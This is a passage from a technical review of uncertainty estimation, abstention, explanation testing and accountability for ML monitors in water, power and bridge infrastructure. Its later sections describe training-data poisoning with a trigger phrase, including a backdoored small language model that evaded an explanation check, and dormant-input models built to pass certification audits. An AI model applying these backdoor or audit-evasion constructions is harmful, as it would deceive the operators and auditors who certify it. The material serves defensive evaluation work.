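Here err_t is 1 if the interval missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α at 0.05 and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0095 and widens the next interval, while a hit raises α_t by 0.0005 and narrows it slightly. The changes balance at one miss for every 19 hits. With these settings, the observed error rate must be within one percentage point of 5% after 10,000 predictions, however the data change.

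This restores coverage only in the long run. Intervals can be too narrow for weeks after a pump replacement and too wide later, while coverage still averages 95%. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) improves on this by limiting the coverage error over shorter periods, without requiring the size of the shift to be known in advance.

Adaptive methods also need the true answer soon after each prediction. For a forecast tank level, it arrives with the next reading, but an inspector may not confirm a crack for months. In anomaly detection, adaptation can also hide a slow leak. The leak makes the predictions miss, so the method widens its intervals until they include the leak, and alarms become rarer. An adaptive alarm system therefore also needs a fixed outer limit.

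### Unfamiliar inputs and drift

Low confidence can mean that the evidence is ambiguous. *Uncertainty-aware damage identification in short-span bridges via physics-informed variational autoencoder* (Fernandez-Navamuel, Omella and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range for the stiffness lost in each part of a simulated bridge. When noise masks light damage, the range is wide, so the engineer can see that the bridge may or may not be healthy. But when an input is unlike anything in the training data, a model may be wrong with high confidence.

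Detectors of unfamiliar inputs often measure how far a new input is from the closest training examples and flag it if the distance exceeds a limit. Sometimes temperature alone is enough to identify unfamiliar conditions. On the KW51 railway bridge, *Confidence Intervals for Conditional Covariances of Natural Frequencies* (2025) found that estimates were less reliable in hot weather, for which there were few data, much as on the Hamburg bridge around 10 °C. A monitoring system could mark its results on such days as doubtful.

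Drift is a change that builds up over many readings, so drift detectors compare a recent period with a reference period. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes two such checks. One tracks average entropy, which measures how evenly a model divides its probability between possible answers. For a model that answers yes or no, entropy is 0.08 bits at 99% confidence and 0.88 bits at 70%. The other recalculates the calibration error as confirmed answers come in, which is more direct but slower.

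Sensor drift can make a detector unreliable. According to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, the water-quality analysers in the SWaT water testbed drifted by up to 18 standard deviations between the normal and attack recordings, because reagents ran down and probes became dirty. This drift and a numerical fault in the data scaling held one detector's F1 at 0.27, with only 16% of its alarms correct. Removing the analysers and fixing the scaling raised F1 to 0.756. However, a plant can't just switch off its water-quality analysers, since they may reveal a dosing fault. In *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift*, Li, Malialis and colleagues (2025) used two thresholds to separate sensor offsets from contamination in chlorine readings, and tested the method on two realistic water networks.

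Detecting a shift in the data doesn't show how much harm the shift does. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard detectors found a shift in all eight, but the loss of coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70%, and the detectors' readings hardly predicted which tasks would lose the most. In the worst cases entropy fell, meaning the models became more confident as they failed, so a check only for rising entropy would have missed the problem. A drift alarm is therefore a reason to collect confirmed answers and retest the model, and the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model is still reliable.

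### Abstention and its price

A model abstains when it declines to answer and passes the case on. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists consulting a human expert, using a more powerful model and collecting more data as possible next steps. The rule for when to abstain in effect sets the model's competence envelope, the range of cases in which people can rely on it.

Under Chow's rule, a classical rule explained in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026), a model should abstain when the expected loss from its best available answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. If a review costs $300 and a wrong diagnosis costs $5,000, the model should send any case with more than a 6% chance of error for review. A model with a stated confidence of 95% would therefore answer. If it is right only 80% of the time, wrong diagnoses cost an average of $1,000 for each case it answers,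 more than three times the price of a review.

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) treats good calibration as a core requirement for abstention. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that it isn't strictly necessary, since a correction that preserves the order of the cases doesn't change which ones rank as least certain. Each position fits a different rule for abstaining. A utility that always reviews the least certain 10% of cases needs only a good ranking, while one that compares the risk with the cost of a review needs calibrated probabilities.

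A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among answered cases as the model answers fewer of them. ("Coverage" here means the share of cases answered, unlike in conformal prediction.) Phung and colleagues provide several points on this curve for their three-sensor grid model:

| Simulated grid | Error rate with no abstention | Error rate after handing over the least certain 10% | Share handed over to reach a 1% error rate |
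|---|---|---|---|
| 34-node | 3.5% | 0% | 4% |
| 13-node | 8.1% | 2.4% | 13% |
| 123-node | 10.2% | 4.4% | 16% |

Without abstention, the model makes 81 errors per 1,000 faults on the 13-node grid. Sending the 100 least certain cases to staff removes about 60 of these errors, which is 1.7 reviews per error removed. Sending the next 29 removes about 12 more, at 2.3 reviews per error. If each review takes half an hour, reaching the 1% error rate takes about 65 hours of staff time per 1,000 faults. The model would have been right about more than 50 of the 129 reviewed cases.

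The calculation also assumes that the reviewer gets the answer right. More than half of the least certain cases on this grid were high-resistance faults, although these made up a fifth of all faults. High-resistance faults barely change the voltage, so an engineer looking at the same three readings would probably do no better. The reviewer needs other data, such as current measurements or findings from a patrol of the line.

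Phung and colleagues tested abstention only under reference conditions. When they trained the model at low load and tested it at high load, its accuracy without abstention fell by one to three percentage points. They don't report whether its confidence fell in the same cases, so the 4 to 16% abstention rate needed for a 1% error rate may be too low on a heavily loaded grid.

### Deciding when to dig for a leak

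*Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests abstention under much larger changes. The system compares pressure readings with a simulation of the water network. Possible explanations for the readings include leaks in each zone, surges in demand, sensor faults and wrongly set valves. The system recommends digging only if the evidence passes six checks. Among other requirements, the best explanation must have a clear lead over the next-best, and a simulated leak must reproduce the readings. Otherwise, the system requests more measurements or refers the decision to a person.

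| Test | Correct zone if it must answer | Recommended digging | Correct when it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network, 300 leaks and 250 other events | 82% of leaks | 223 | 214 (96%) |
| L-Town, a public benchmark with an inexact network model, 33 leaks | 15% | 4 | 4 |
| City D, 194 real repair locations with simulated pressures | 12% | 5 | 3 |

The harder tests mainly caused the system to answer less often. More sensor noise on the first network had a similar effect. As noise rose from 2 to 10 cm of water pressure, accuracy fell from 94% to 71% when the system had to answer every case, but the share of digging recommendations that were correct fell only from 98% to 91%.

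Four correct answers out of four on L-Town are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from 40% to 100%. On the first network, the paper compares its 96% with a simple method that finds the right zone for only 32% of leaks, but its own system already reaches 82% without abstention. An ordinary confidence threshold calibrated on labelled events did slightly better than the six checks, at 99.4% against 97.9%. The checks are more useful where a utility has no labels for setting a threshold.

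Abstaining also leaves leaks unrepaired. Even on the first network, the system sent diggers to the right zone for only 214 of the 300 leaks. In City D it recommended no digging for 189 of 194 leaks, because the typical leak changed the pressure by 2 millimetres and the simulated sensor noise was 15 centimetres. A better algorithm could not recover much from such readings. Mu and colleagues therefore added a cheaper response, which sends a crew with listening equipment when the flow into a district rises. With simulated flow meters, this method picked the correct district for 85 of the 194 leaks and never picked a wrong one.

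A utility has to plan for how many cases its staff will need to review when conditions change, as well as on an ordinary day. Suppose a plant's model flags 5% of its 1,000 monthly cases for review, and each review takes 20 minutes. The reviews would take about 17 hours a month. If the share rose to 95%, as it did for the power plant in the heat, they would take about 317 hours, roughly a month's work for two full-time engineers. Those engineers would probably be needed elsewhere in a heatwave, so the plant also needs a fallback that doesn't depend on reviewers, such as conventional alarm limits.

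## Testing whether explanations are true and useful

An engineer who receives an alarm, or a case the model declined to decide, needs to know where in the plant to look. A confidence score doesn't provide that information, so developers often add an explanation, such as a ranking of sensors or a heat map over a photograph. The explanation can be wrong even when the alarm is right, so it needs separate tests.

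### How attribution works

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the model's output. Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025), in *ShaTS*, describe SHAP as the standard toolkit for this. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the players who produced it. The value for sensor i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

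Here n is the number of sensors, and the sum runs over every group S of sensors other than i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the sensors in S keep their actual readings and the rest take readings from a background set of recorded data. The formula is equivalent to replacing background readings with actual ones, one sensor at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when sensor i's reading is replaced.

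Suppose a detector watches a tank through a level sensor and a flow meter, and raises an alarm with a score of 0.9.

| Sensors with their actual readings | Anomaly score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Flow meter only | 0.2 |
| Level sensor only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The level sensor raises the score by 0.4 if it comes first and by 0.7 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.55. The flow meter's value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.8, the gap between the alarm score and the background score.

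For a plant with 44 sensors and actuators, the software would have to evaluate almost nine trillion groups per device, so it uses a sample. More seriously, mixing actual and background readings can create physically impossible states, for which the model's score may mean very little.

For photographs, a common method is Grad-CAM. An image network turns a photograph into a stack of small grids, called feature maps, which record where certain patterns occur. To explain why a network reported a cracked rail, Grad-CAM does the following:

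1. It gives each map a weight, which is the average amount by which the "crack" score would rise if the map's values rose slightly.
2. In each grid cell, it multiplies every map's value by its weight and adds the results.
3. It sets negative totals to zero and stretches the grid over the photograph as a heat map.

Suppose one map responds to thin dark lines and has a weight of 0.8, while another responds to shiny metal and has a weight of −0.3. A cell on the crack with values of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.69. A shiny cell with values of 0.2 and 0.8 gets −0.08, which is set to zero. If the grid is 7 by 7 and the photograph is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the resulting map can show the area around a hairline crack but not its outline.

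### Fidelity, stability and localisation

Explanation fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Testers can check it by deletion, replacing each sensor's readings in turn with normal ones and seeing whether the score falls most for the top-ranked sensor. In the tank example, replacing the level readings lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, while replacing the flow readings lowers it only to 0.5, so the ranking passes. Checking that the shares add up to 0.8 is a much weaker test, because an explanation that gave the whole 0.8 to the flow meter would also pass.

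Stability means that small changes in the input or the conditions change the explanation only slightly. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, apply the idea to a whole model. They compare its overall attribution profile φ with a reference profile φ₀:

S = 1 − cos(φ, φ₀)

S is zero when the inputs have the same relative importance in both profiles. If the level sensor and flow meter swapped their shares of 0.55 and 0.25, S would be about 0.25, above the limit of 0.20 that Shakhovska and colleagues use. Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, since one that attributed every alarm to the same sensor would be perfectly stable.

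An engineer responding to an alarm cares about localisation, which is whether the component at fault appears near the top of the ranking. A faithful explanation can fail this test. For example, if an attacker freezes the level sensor and the model reacts to the downstream pressure, a faithful explanation ranks the pressure sensor first and the engineer goes to the wrong place.

*From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) models which combinations of readings are normal for a plant and ranks the variables that make its current state unusual. On data from SWaT, a water treatment testbed, the top-ranked variable was always a correct one once the model included enough of the plant's variables. The paper compares the method with only one other, which scored close to zero. Because the method explains the plant's state and not a detector's decisions, even a perfect result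 wouldn't show whether a utility's own detector relies on sensible evidence.

### Finding the attacked component

SWaT suits localisation tests because the researchers who staged its attacks recorded which sensors and actuators they manipulated. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) describes one earlier study that located eight of ten attacks and another that tested only two. Its own, much larger test used 156 manipulations from SWaT, the WADI water network and a simulated chemical plant.

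The simplest method ranks sensors and actuators by how far their readings are from the detector's predictions. At the moment of detection, it ranked the manipulated sensor or actuator first in only 8% to 39% of detected attacks, depending on the detector. SHAP and two other attribution methods did worse on average.

Timing was a large part of the problem. The table shows the manipulated component's average rank for one of the neural networks, which takes the last 50 time steps as input. A lower number is better.

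| Time steps from start of attack to detection | Attacks detected | Ranking by error | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 52 | 25% | 28% |
| 50–99 | 10 | 23% | 11% |
| 100 or more | 41 | 10% | 18% |

When an alarm comes early, most of the 50 readings in the window still predate the attack. By the time of a late alarm, the start of the attack has left the window and other parts of the plant have reacted. SHAP did best between these two points, but only 10 of the 103 detections came then. Investigators can choose that moment afterwards, but a control room can't because nobody knows yet when the attack began. Fung and colleagues see potential for using attribution in such investigations. They also found that combining several attribution methods worked better than using any one of them alone.

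ShaTS calculates one Shapley value for all of a sensor's readings in a time window, whereas the usual SHAP approach calculates one for each reading and adds them up later. Franco de la Peña and colleagues tested both on a SWaT detector that had an accuracy of 98.1% and caught 21 of 28 attacks. They report that ShaTS identified an affected component in 14 of the 21 and SHAP in 6, though their attack-by-attack results rank a correct component first in only 13 and 5. ShaTS identified the correct stage of the plant, out of six, in 19 attacks and SHAP in 8.

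In those results, ShaTS was right in all nine attacks that manipulated only sensors, but in just four of the twelve that involved a pump, valve or other actuator. Fung and colleagues had likewise found small manipulations of actuators hardest to locate. A large share of the blame isn't a reliable sign of a correct answer. In two attacks, ShaTS assigned about 90% of the blame to pump P102, although the attackers had manipulated pump P101 and other components.

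The detector was tested on an easier task than it would face in real use. Its developers cut the recording into 1,000-second segments and tested the detector on the last fifth of each, so the training data often included an earlier part of the same attack. This may have improved the explanations as well.

### Comparing an alarm with similar normal states

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, try to avoid the impossible states that SHAP can create. Their method works on a window of 50 readings per sensor:

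1. It sets one sensor aside and searches the normal data for the three windows in which the other sensors behaved most similarly.
2. It replaces the chosen sensor's readings with those from the three windows and records the average fall in the anomaly score.
3. It repeats this for every sensor and ranks them by the fall.

If a tank's inlet is open, the replacement level readings come from times when it was open. Mishra and colleagues prove that the result differs from that of ordinary replacement by at most L × W, where L limits how fast the score can change with the sensor's readings and W measures how far the sensor's normal readings in the current state differ from its normal readings overall. Because this is only an upper limit, tests are needed to show that the difference matters.

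On SWaT, the top three places contained 54% of the affected components on average, compared with 39% for ShaTS and 5.5% for SHAP. Picking three of the 51 components at random would find 5.9%, so SHAP did no better than guessing.

Results varied sharply between attacks, which the average doesn't show. The method placed every affected component in the top three for 17 of the 36 attacks and some of them for 5. For the other 14, it placed none in the top three, although the detector it was explaining had an F1 of 0.926. The next table lists some of these results beside those for ShaTS, but it doesn't show which method is better because the two studies used different detectors.

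| Attack | Manipulated component | Ranked first by ShaTS (share of blame) | In the conditional method's top three? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valve MV101 | Level sensor LIT101 (31.4%) | Yes |
| 2 | Pump P102 | Pump P102 (82.1%) | Yes |
| 7 | Level sensor LIT301 | Level sensor LIT301 (47.7%) | Yes |
| 17 | Valve MV303 | Valve MV301 (40.7%) | No |
| 19 | Chemical sensor AIT504 | Chemical sensor AIT504 (91.7%) | No |
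| 36 | Level sensor LIT101 | Level sensor LIT101 (14.5%) | No |

A better detector doesn't necessarily bring better explanations. When Mishra and colleagues switched to a detector with a slightly higher F1 of 0.934, the share of affected components ranked in the top three fell from 54% to 43%. Window length mattered even more, as the share was 59% with 5 readings and 29% with 200. A supplier should therefore fix the window length before the test, like an alarm threshold.

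Mishra and colleagues also tried the method on an operating blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. Process engineers judged that the method identified the right group of sensors in nearly all the anomalies they examined. This is encouraging because the anomalies were not staged attacks on a testbed, but the paper gives no count and the data are confidential.

### The separation theorem

Shakhovska and colleagues argue that a buyer should care how a detector reaches its results, because two models can give the same results on all the data used to certify them and still behave differently later. An engineer looking for a fault may not care how the detector reached its result.

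Their theorem covers every measure that testers can calculate from the inputs, correct answers and model outputs in the certification data, including accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage. For any fidelity gap below 1 and any loss of accuracy below 50 percentage points, two models can have identical results on all these measures while their explanations differ in fidelity by at least that gap and their accuracy in later conditions differs by at least that loss.

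The proof uses a dormant input, v, which is zero throughout the certification data:

1. Take a reliable model with score s(x) that ignores v. Build a second model with score s(x) + W × v, where W is a large number.
2. In the certification data v is always zero, so the two scores are the same in every case. Every measure based on them is therefore the same too.
3. The second model's sensitivity to v is W, while the reliable model's is zero. A large enough W makes the gap between their attribution profiles as wide as required.
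4. When v becomes 1 in service, the second model's score shifts by W and its verdict can flip. If this happens often enough, its accuracy falls by the required amount.

For example, each of two hypothetical pump monitors raises an alarm when its score is above zero. The variable "backup" is 1 when the station runs on its backup generator. The utility certified both monitors while the station was running on mains power.

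Model A: score = 4 × vibration − 2

Model B: score = 4 × vibration − 2 − 8 × backup

| Case | Vibration | Backup | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy pump, mains power | 0.2 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Faulty pump, mains power | 1.2 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Faulty pump, backup power | 1.2 | 1 | 2.8 | −5.2 |

A million more recordings on mains power wouldn't distinguish model A from model B, but their sensitivities do. These are 4 and 0 for model A and 4 and 8 for model B, which gives an S of 0.55.

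Shakhovska and colleagues tested the construction on synthetic data, using a dummy input with a weight of 8. The two models made identical predictions on the certification data, but fidelity was 1 for the reliable model and 0.19 for the other. Once the dummy input became active, the reliable model was 82% accurate and the other 41%. Even if the input varies slightly in the certification data instead of staying at exactly zero, the measured results differ only slightly, while the explanations remain very different.

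### The competence envelope

Shakhovska and colleagues turn the theorem into a rule for when to rely on a model. Their competence envelope is the range of operating conditions in which both the predictions and the explanations are good enough. In most of their experiments, this means conformal coverage of at least 88%, against a target of 90%, and an S of at most 0.20.

In their main test, a simple linear model predicts from the text of a Telegram message whether users will forward it widely, a task unrelated to infrastructure. The models in the table were trained on messages from January 2026.

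| Test month | Training messages | Accuracy | Coverage | S | Inside the envelope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,000 | 87% | 95% | 0.13 | Yes |
| January | 300 | 72% | 91% | 0.33 | No, explanation unstable |
| May | 4,000 | 66% | 81% | 0.13 | No, coverage too low |
| May | 300 | 61% | 84% | 0.33 | No, both fail |

They conclude that each check catches failures the other misses, and they found the same pattern on Reddit posts about climate and with several other types of model. The result is less impressive than it looks because, with 300 training messages, coverage stayed high but accuracy had dropped by 15 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would have caught the problem. S also can't reflect the change between January and May, because it depends only on the trained model and a fixed reference.

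An attack on the training data gives a stronger reason to check explanations. The attacker adds a rare phrase to some widely forwarded training messages, and later adds the same phrase to other messages to fool the model.

| Share of those messages with the phrase | Accuracy | Coverage | S | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 90% | 0.10 | 28% |
| 15% | 75% | 89% | 0.11 | 66% |
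| 80% | 89% | 90% | 0.18 | 88% |

Accuracy improved as the attack grew stronger, because the planted phrase made the contaminated data easier to classify. S also rose but never reached 0.20, so even the most heavily poisoned model would have passed the envelope check. A more detailed comparison would have worked better, because half of the twenty inputs whose importance grew most were fragments of the phrase, and an engineer could notice them by reading the list.

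A similar attack on a small language model succeeded at least 99% of the time. The explanation check missed it because the check used only messages without the trigger. Shakhovska and colleagues report this as a limitation of their method.

They also tested whether the two kinds of evidence together predict a model's true error. Adding the explanation measure raised the share of variation in that error explained from 57% to 67% on Reddit, but only from 75% to 76% on Telegram.

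Their one infrastructure example covers 17 war-damaged bridges near Kyiv. A threshold on satellite radar data classified ten as damaged, and a check on data quality referred two of those to inspectors. The check is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't test an explanation. The envelope therefore still needs a test on a model that monitors a working plant or bridge.

### How far the theorem reaches

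The theorem proves that such pairs of models exist, but not that they are common. There is some reason to think that milder cases happen by accident. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that scored nearly the same on standard photographs but very differently on pixelated ones. Dormant inputs are also common in infrastructure. In SWaT, seven of the 51 sensors and actuators never change, and Franco de la Peña and colleagues removed them before training. If they had left these inputs in as constant zeros, training would not have adjusted a neural network's weights for them, and those weights could have kept their random starting values.

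The explanation check requires a reference profile that engineers already trust. If a supplier's first model contains a backdoor and the utility uses that model as the reference, S is zero despite the backdoor. A large S doesn't prove there is a problem either, since retraining a model for a new pump should change which inputs matter. Engineers could instead list in advance which sensors should matter for each fault, but that requires knowledge of the process and may miss unexpected relationships.

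The most important objection is that testers aren't limited to the certification data. In the proof, the explanation profile comes from reference inputs that include active values of v. A tester with those inputs could run both models on them and compare the verdicts. Setting "backup" to 1 in a single recorded fault exposes model B without access to its workings. Shakhovska and colleagues accept that tests on later conditions fall outside their theorem. They still conclude that a buyer without access to a model's internals can't certify it against this kind of failure, but this holds only if the buyer can't choose the inputs.

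Looking inside doesn't always work either. Consider a third pump monitor:

Model C: score = 4 × vibration − 2 − 16 × max(0, backup − 0.5)

It gives the same scores as model B on both mains and backup power. But when "backup" is 0, a small change in "backup" has no effect, so the model's sensitivities on the certification data match those of the reliable model A. An explanation based on those sensitivities would not show the difference either.

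Changing one input at a time takes only 51 tests per recorded case on a plant like SWaT, but it fails when a trigger depends on a combination of inputs. If five sensors must each be at one particular level out of ten, there are about 235 billion possibilities. Access to the model's internals seems most valuable here, because it could narrow the search. For a single dormant input, listing everything that stayed constant during certification and then varying each item takes less work than examining the internals, and the results are easier to interpret.

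### Interpretable models or explanations added afterwards

Some researchers think developers should avoid the fidelity problem by using models that people can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019, arguing that an explanation added to an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. In a linear model, each input's contribution is its weight times its distance from its average, and these contributions add up exactly to the difference between the model's score and the average score, so no approximation is needed.

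Results on water data suggest that the loss of accuracy can be small. Principal component analysis, a linear method, matched or beat the deep networks in Sarfraz and colleagues' comparison, and it withstood contaminated training data much better than most of the detectors in Ozbek and colleagues' test. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems* describes a neural network restricted to the plant's physical connections. It needs fewer parameters than other detectors and reportedly performs about as well as the best of them.

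However, a simple model doesn't necessarily help an engineer find the fault. One of Fung and colleagues' detectors uses a linear formula to predict each reading from the same sensor's earlier readings. It detected 128 of the 156 manipulations, but the manipulated component had the largest error in only 10 of those 128, or 8%. The figure for their best neural network was 39%. The linear detector probably did worse because it models each sensor separately, so it can't distinguish the original manipulation from the plant's reaction to it.

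A simple model can also be too large for people to read. Shakhovska and colleagues' linear text model has 6,000 inputs, which nobody would check one by one. A readable formula based on individual pixels would be of little use for photographs, so a crack detector will probably need heat maps or something similar. For sensor data, it seems reasonable to start with a simple model and require the supplier of a complex one to show how it improves detection or localisation.

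### Does a well-tested model need an explanation?

One view is that explanations are unnecessary if a model has passed demanding tests across its operating conditions. Engineers can verify a detection rate, whereas an explanation may look convincing and be wrong. The SWaT results support this concern, since even the conditional method gave no correct lead in 14 of 36 attacks. In those cases, an operator who trusted it would have started searching in the wrong place, while one who had only an alarm might have searched more evenly.

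Many people who want to use these systems take the opposite view. Subhash Lakshminarayana of the University of Warwick told Communications of the ACM that poor interpretability and a lack of explanations are "a major barrier" to using machine-learning detectors in practice. Mishra and colleagues make a similar point about their industrial partner, the engineering company Paul Wurth. A blast furnace process lasts for hours, so an alarm is useful only if it helps staff find the cause before they lose material.

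Even an unreliable ranking can save time. Suppose an engineer checks SWaT's 51 components one by one until reaching one that the attacker manipulated. With a single manipulated component and no explanation, this takes 26 checks on average. The conditional method put an affected component in the top three in 22 of 36 attacks, so the engineer would find it in about two checks. In the other 14, the engineer would waste three checks and need about 24 more. The average is roughly 12 checks, less than half as many. This assumes that the engineer keeps searching after the first three checks fail, rather than repairing a healthy component and resetting the alarm.

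The value of an explanation, and the test it should pass, therefore depend on its use. For sending out a repair crew, localisation matters most, and a separate diagnostic tool that doesn't use the detector's reasoning would work just as well. For finding out why a detector raised a false alarm, fidelity is essential, because a plausible account of what happened in the plant won't help a developer correct the model. An explanation can also be too slow to use. The conditional method takes about 22 seconds per window, which is acceptable for a repair crew but far too slow for a power-line relay, where it could help only in the investigation afterwards.

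## Checking accountability and human oversight

Accountability means that people can reconstruct decisions and that identified individuals must answer for them. An explanation of a model's output can show an engineer what the model responded to, but not who set the alarm threshold or why nobody acted on a warning. Accountability depends on the organisation, not the model, so an auditor has to check whether the utility's records and roles are good enough to explain a particular event.

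### Reconstructing a missed alarm

Suppose the main pump at a water pumping station fails at 04:10 one morning in March, and the monitoring model has raised no alarm. The model gives the pump an anomaly score once a minute. An investigator works through the records:

1. **Readings.** The readings that the model received match those in the plant's own archive, so the data link was working.
2. **Model version.** The log names version 3.1 and gives its hash, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if anyone alters the file. The supplier has since installed version 3.2, so the investigator retrieves 3.1 from storage.
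3. **Score.** Replaying the night's readings through version 3.1 gives a score of 0.46 at 22:40, the highest of the night. The log has the same figure.
4. **Threshold.** The operations manager raised the alarm threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 on 20 February. At the old setting, the alarm would have sounded five and a half hours before the pump failed.
5. **Reason.** The manager's note explains that the old setting caused 12 false alarms a night and the new one causes two. Nobody had replayed earlier pump faults to see how many the new setting would miss.

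The miss therefore resulted from a decision about the threshold, for which the manager is accountable. The decision may have been reasonable if staff had started to ignore the alarms, but the manager made it without knowing how it would affect detection. Retraining the model would not have fixed this cause.

Now suppose the utility had logged the scores but not the thresholds or the alarms. The threshold is 0.50 today, but someone may have raised it after the failure. If it was already 0.50 that night, the model generated no alarm. If it was still 0.40, the model did generate one, and the alarm system lost it before it reached the control room. The inquiry could not tell which happened, so it could not determine what to repair or who was responsible.

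Other gaps would stop it at other points:

| Record | What investigators can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Readings the model received | Whether the fault lay in the model or in a sensor or data link |
| Model version | Whether a replay uses the right model (version 3.2 might score the same night at 0.61) |
| Version of the training data | Why the model gave a failing pump such a low score |
| Every score, including those below the threshold | Whether the replay matches what happened |
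| Each threshold, with who set it, when and why | Whether the miss came from the model or from a decision |
| Alarms delivered and operators' responses | Whether an alarm got lost or somebody ignored it |
| Named roles, with deputies for each shift | Who has to answer for the decision |
| Earlier incident reports | Whether the same thing had already happened elsewhere |

A log that contains only alarms is useless for investigating a miss. Storage is a poor excuse for keeping so little. A plant with 51 readings a second, at eight bytes each, produces about 35 megabytes a day, or 13 gigabytes a year. (Photographs from an inspection train take up far more, so a railway may have to choose which ones to keep.)

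An auditor can test the whole set by picking 20 past events at random, including quiet nights, and asking someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct each one from the records alone. If all 20 attempts succeed, the auditor can be 95% confident that the investigator would fail to reconstruct no more than about 14% of such events.

Suppliers may refuse to hand over their models for a replay. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, propose a cryptographic solution called a zero-knowledge proof. The supplier proves that it knows a secret w for which

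C(x, w) = y

In the pump case, C is the model's calculation, x the readings, w the model's internal weights and y the score of 0.46. If the supplier has committed to the approved weights beforehand, the utility can confirm, without seeing the weights, that the approved model produced that score. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software behaved differently under test, as a reason for such checks. However, their worked case is from finance, and such a proof doesn't show that the readings were true or the score sensible. A utility could get much of the benefit more simply by having an independent party hold a copy of every version of the model.

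### What the AI Act requires of a utility and its supplier

The EU AI Act will make some of these records compulsory from December 2027 for monitoring models that count as high-risk. The relevant articles, which the European Commission publishes online, are Article 12 on logs, Article 14 on human oversight, Article 26 on deployers, Article 72 on monitoring after sale and Article 73 on serious incidents. The supplier is normally the provider, and the utility is normally the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

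| Subject | Supplier | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build in automatic recording of events over the system's lifetime | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
| Performance in service | Collect and analyse performance data under a written plan | Follow the instructions and monitor the system; if it may present a risk, suspend it and inform the supplier and the authority |
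| Serious incidents | Report to the authority, investigate and correct | Inform the supplier at once, then any importer or distributor and the authority |

Article 12 sets looser logging requirements for infrastructure than for remote biometric identification, where logs must include, among other things, the input data behind each match and the people who verified it. Infrastructure logs only have to cover events relevant to identifying risks, detecting substantial modifications and monitoring the system. A supplier could argue that a list of alarms is enough, so a utility that also wants scores and threshold changes logged should put them in the contract.

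Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. If a model misses a crack in a photograph taken in January and an inspector finds it in October, the utility may already have deleted the log. Article 26 requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which for a bridge should probably last at least until after the next independent inspection.

Responsibility can also move from the supplier to the utility. Under Article 25, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a utility that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. A utility that retrains a detector on its own data could therefore take on the supplier's duties without intending to. The article also requires a provider and the companies that supply its models or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

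Article 73 gives suppliers 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died, and two for "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure (quoted from the Act in draft guidance by the European Commission, 2025). The time runs from when either the supplier or the utility becomes aware of the incident, so a utility that waits a day before telling its supplier may use up half of a two-day limit. The supplier can send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. In the pump case, replacing version 3.1 overnight without keeping a copy might have been such a change.

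Many infrastructure incidents may fall outside Article 73, however, because it requires providers already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules to report only violations of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that the draft guidance applies this exemption to critical infrastructure under NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, and that other incidents go through the sector's own channels. But the exemption depends on the provider's status, and a small software company may not be subject to NIS 2 even if the utility it supplies is. The utility and its supplier should agree in advance who reports which incidents.

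The failed pump probably wouldn't count as a serious incident if a backup pump took over. A utility that learned only from reportable incidents would learn very little, so it needs an internal reporting process that has a much lower threshold and also covers faults the model missed but a person caught.

### Voluntary guidance from CISA and NIST

The December 2025 guidance by CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies is voluntary, but it is more specific than the Act about logs. It recommends keeping an audit trail with timestamps, inputs and outputs, and giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of users and ordinary machines. Without a separate identity, an investigator might not know whether a person or the model changed a setting.

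The agencies also want suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, along with the usual notices about security flaws. They advise operators to set performance limits below which the plant returns to non-AI systems, and to write procedures for bypassing or replacing a failed model. An auditor can check both by switching the model off during a planned exercise.

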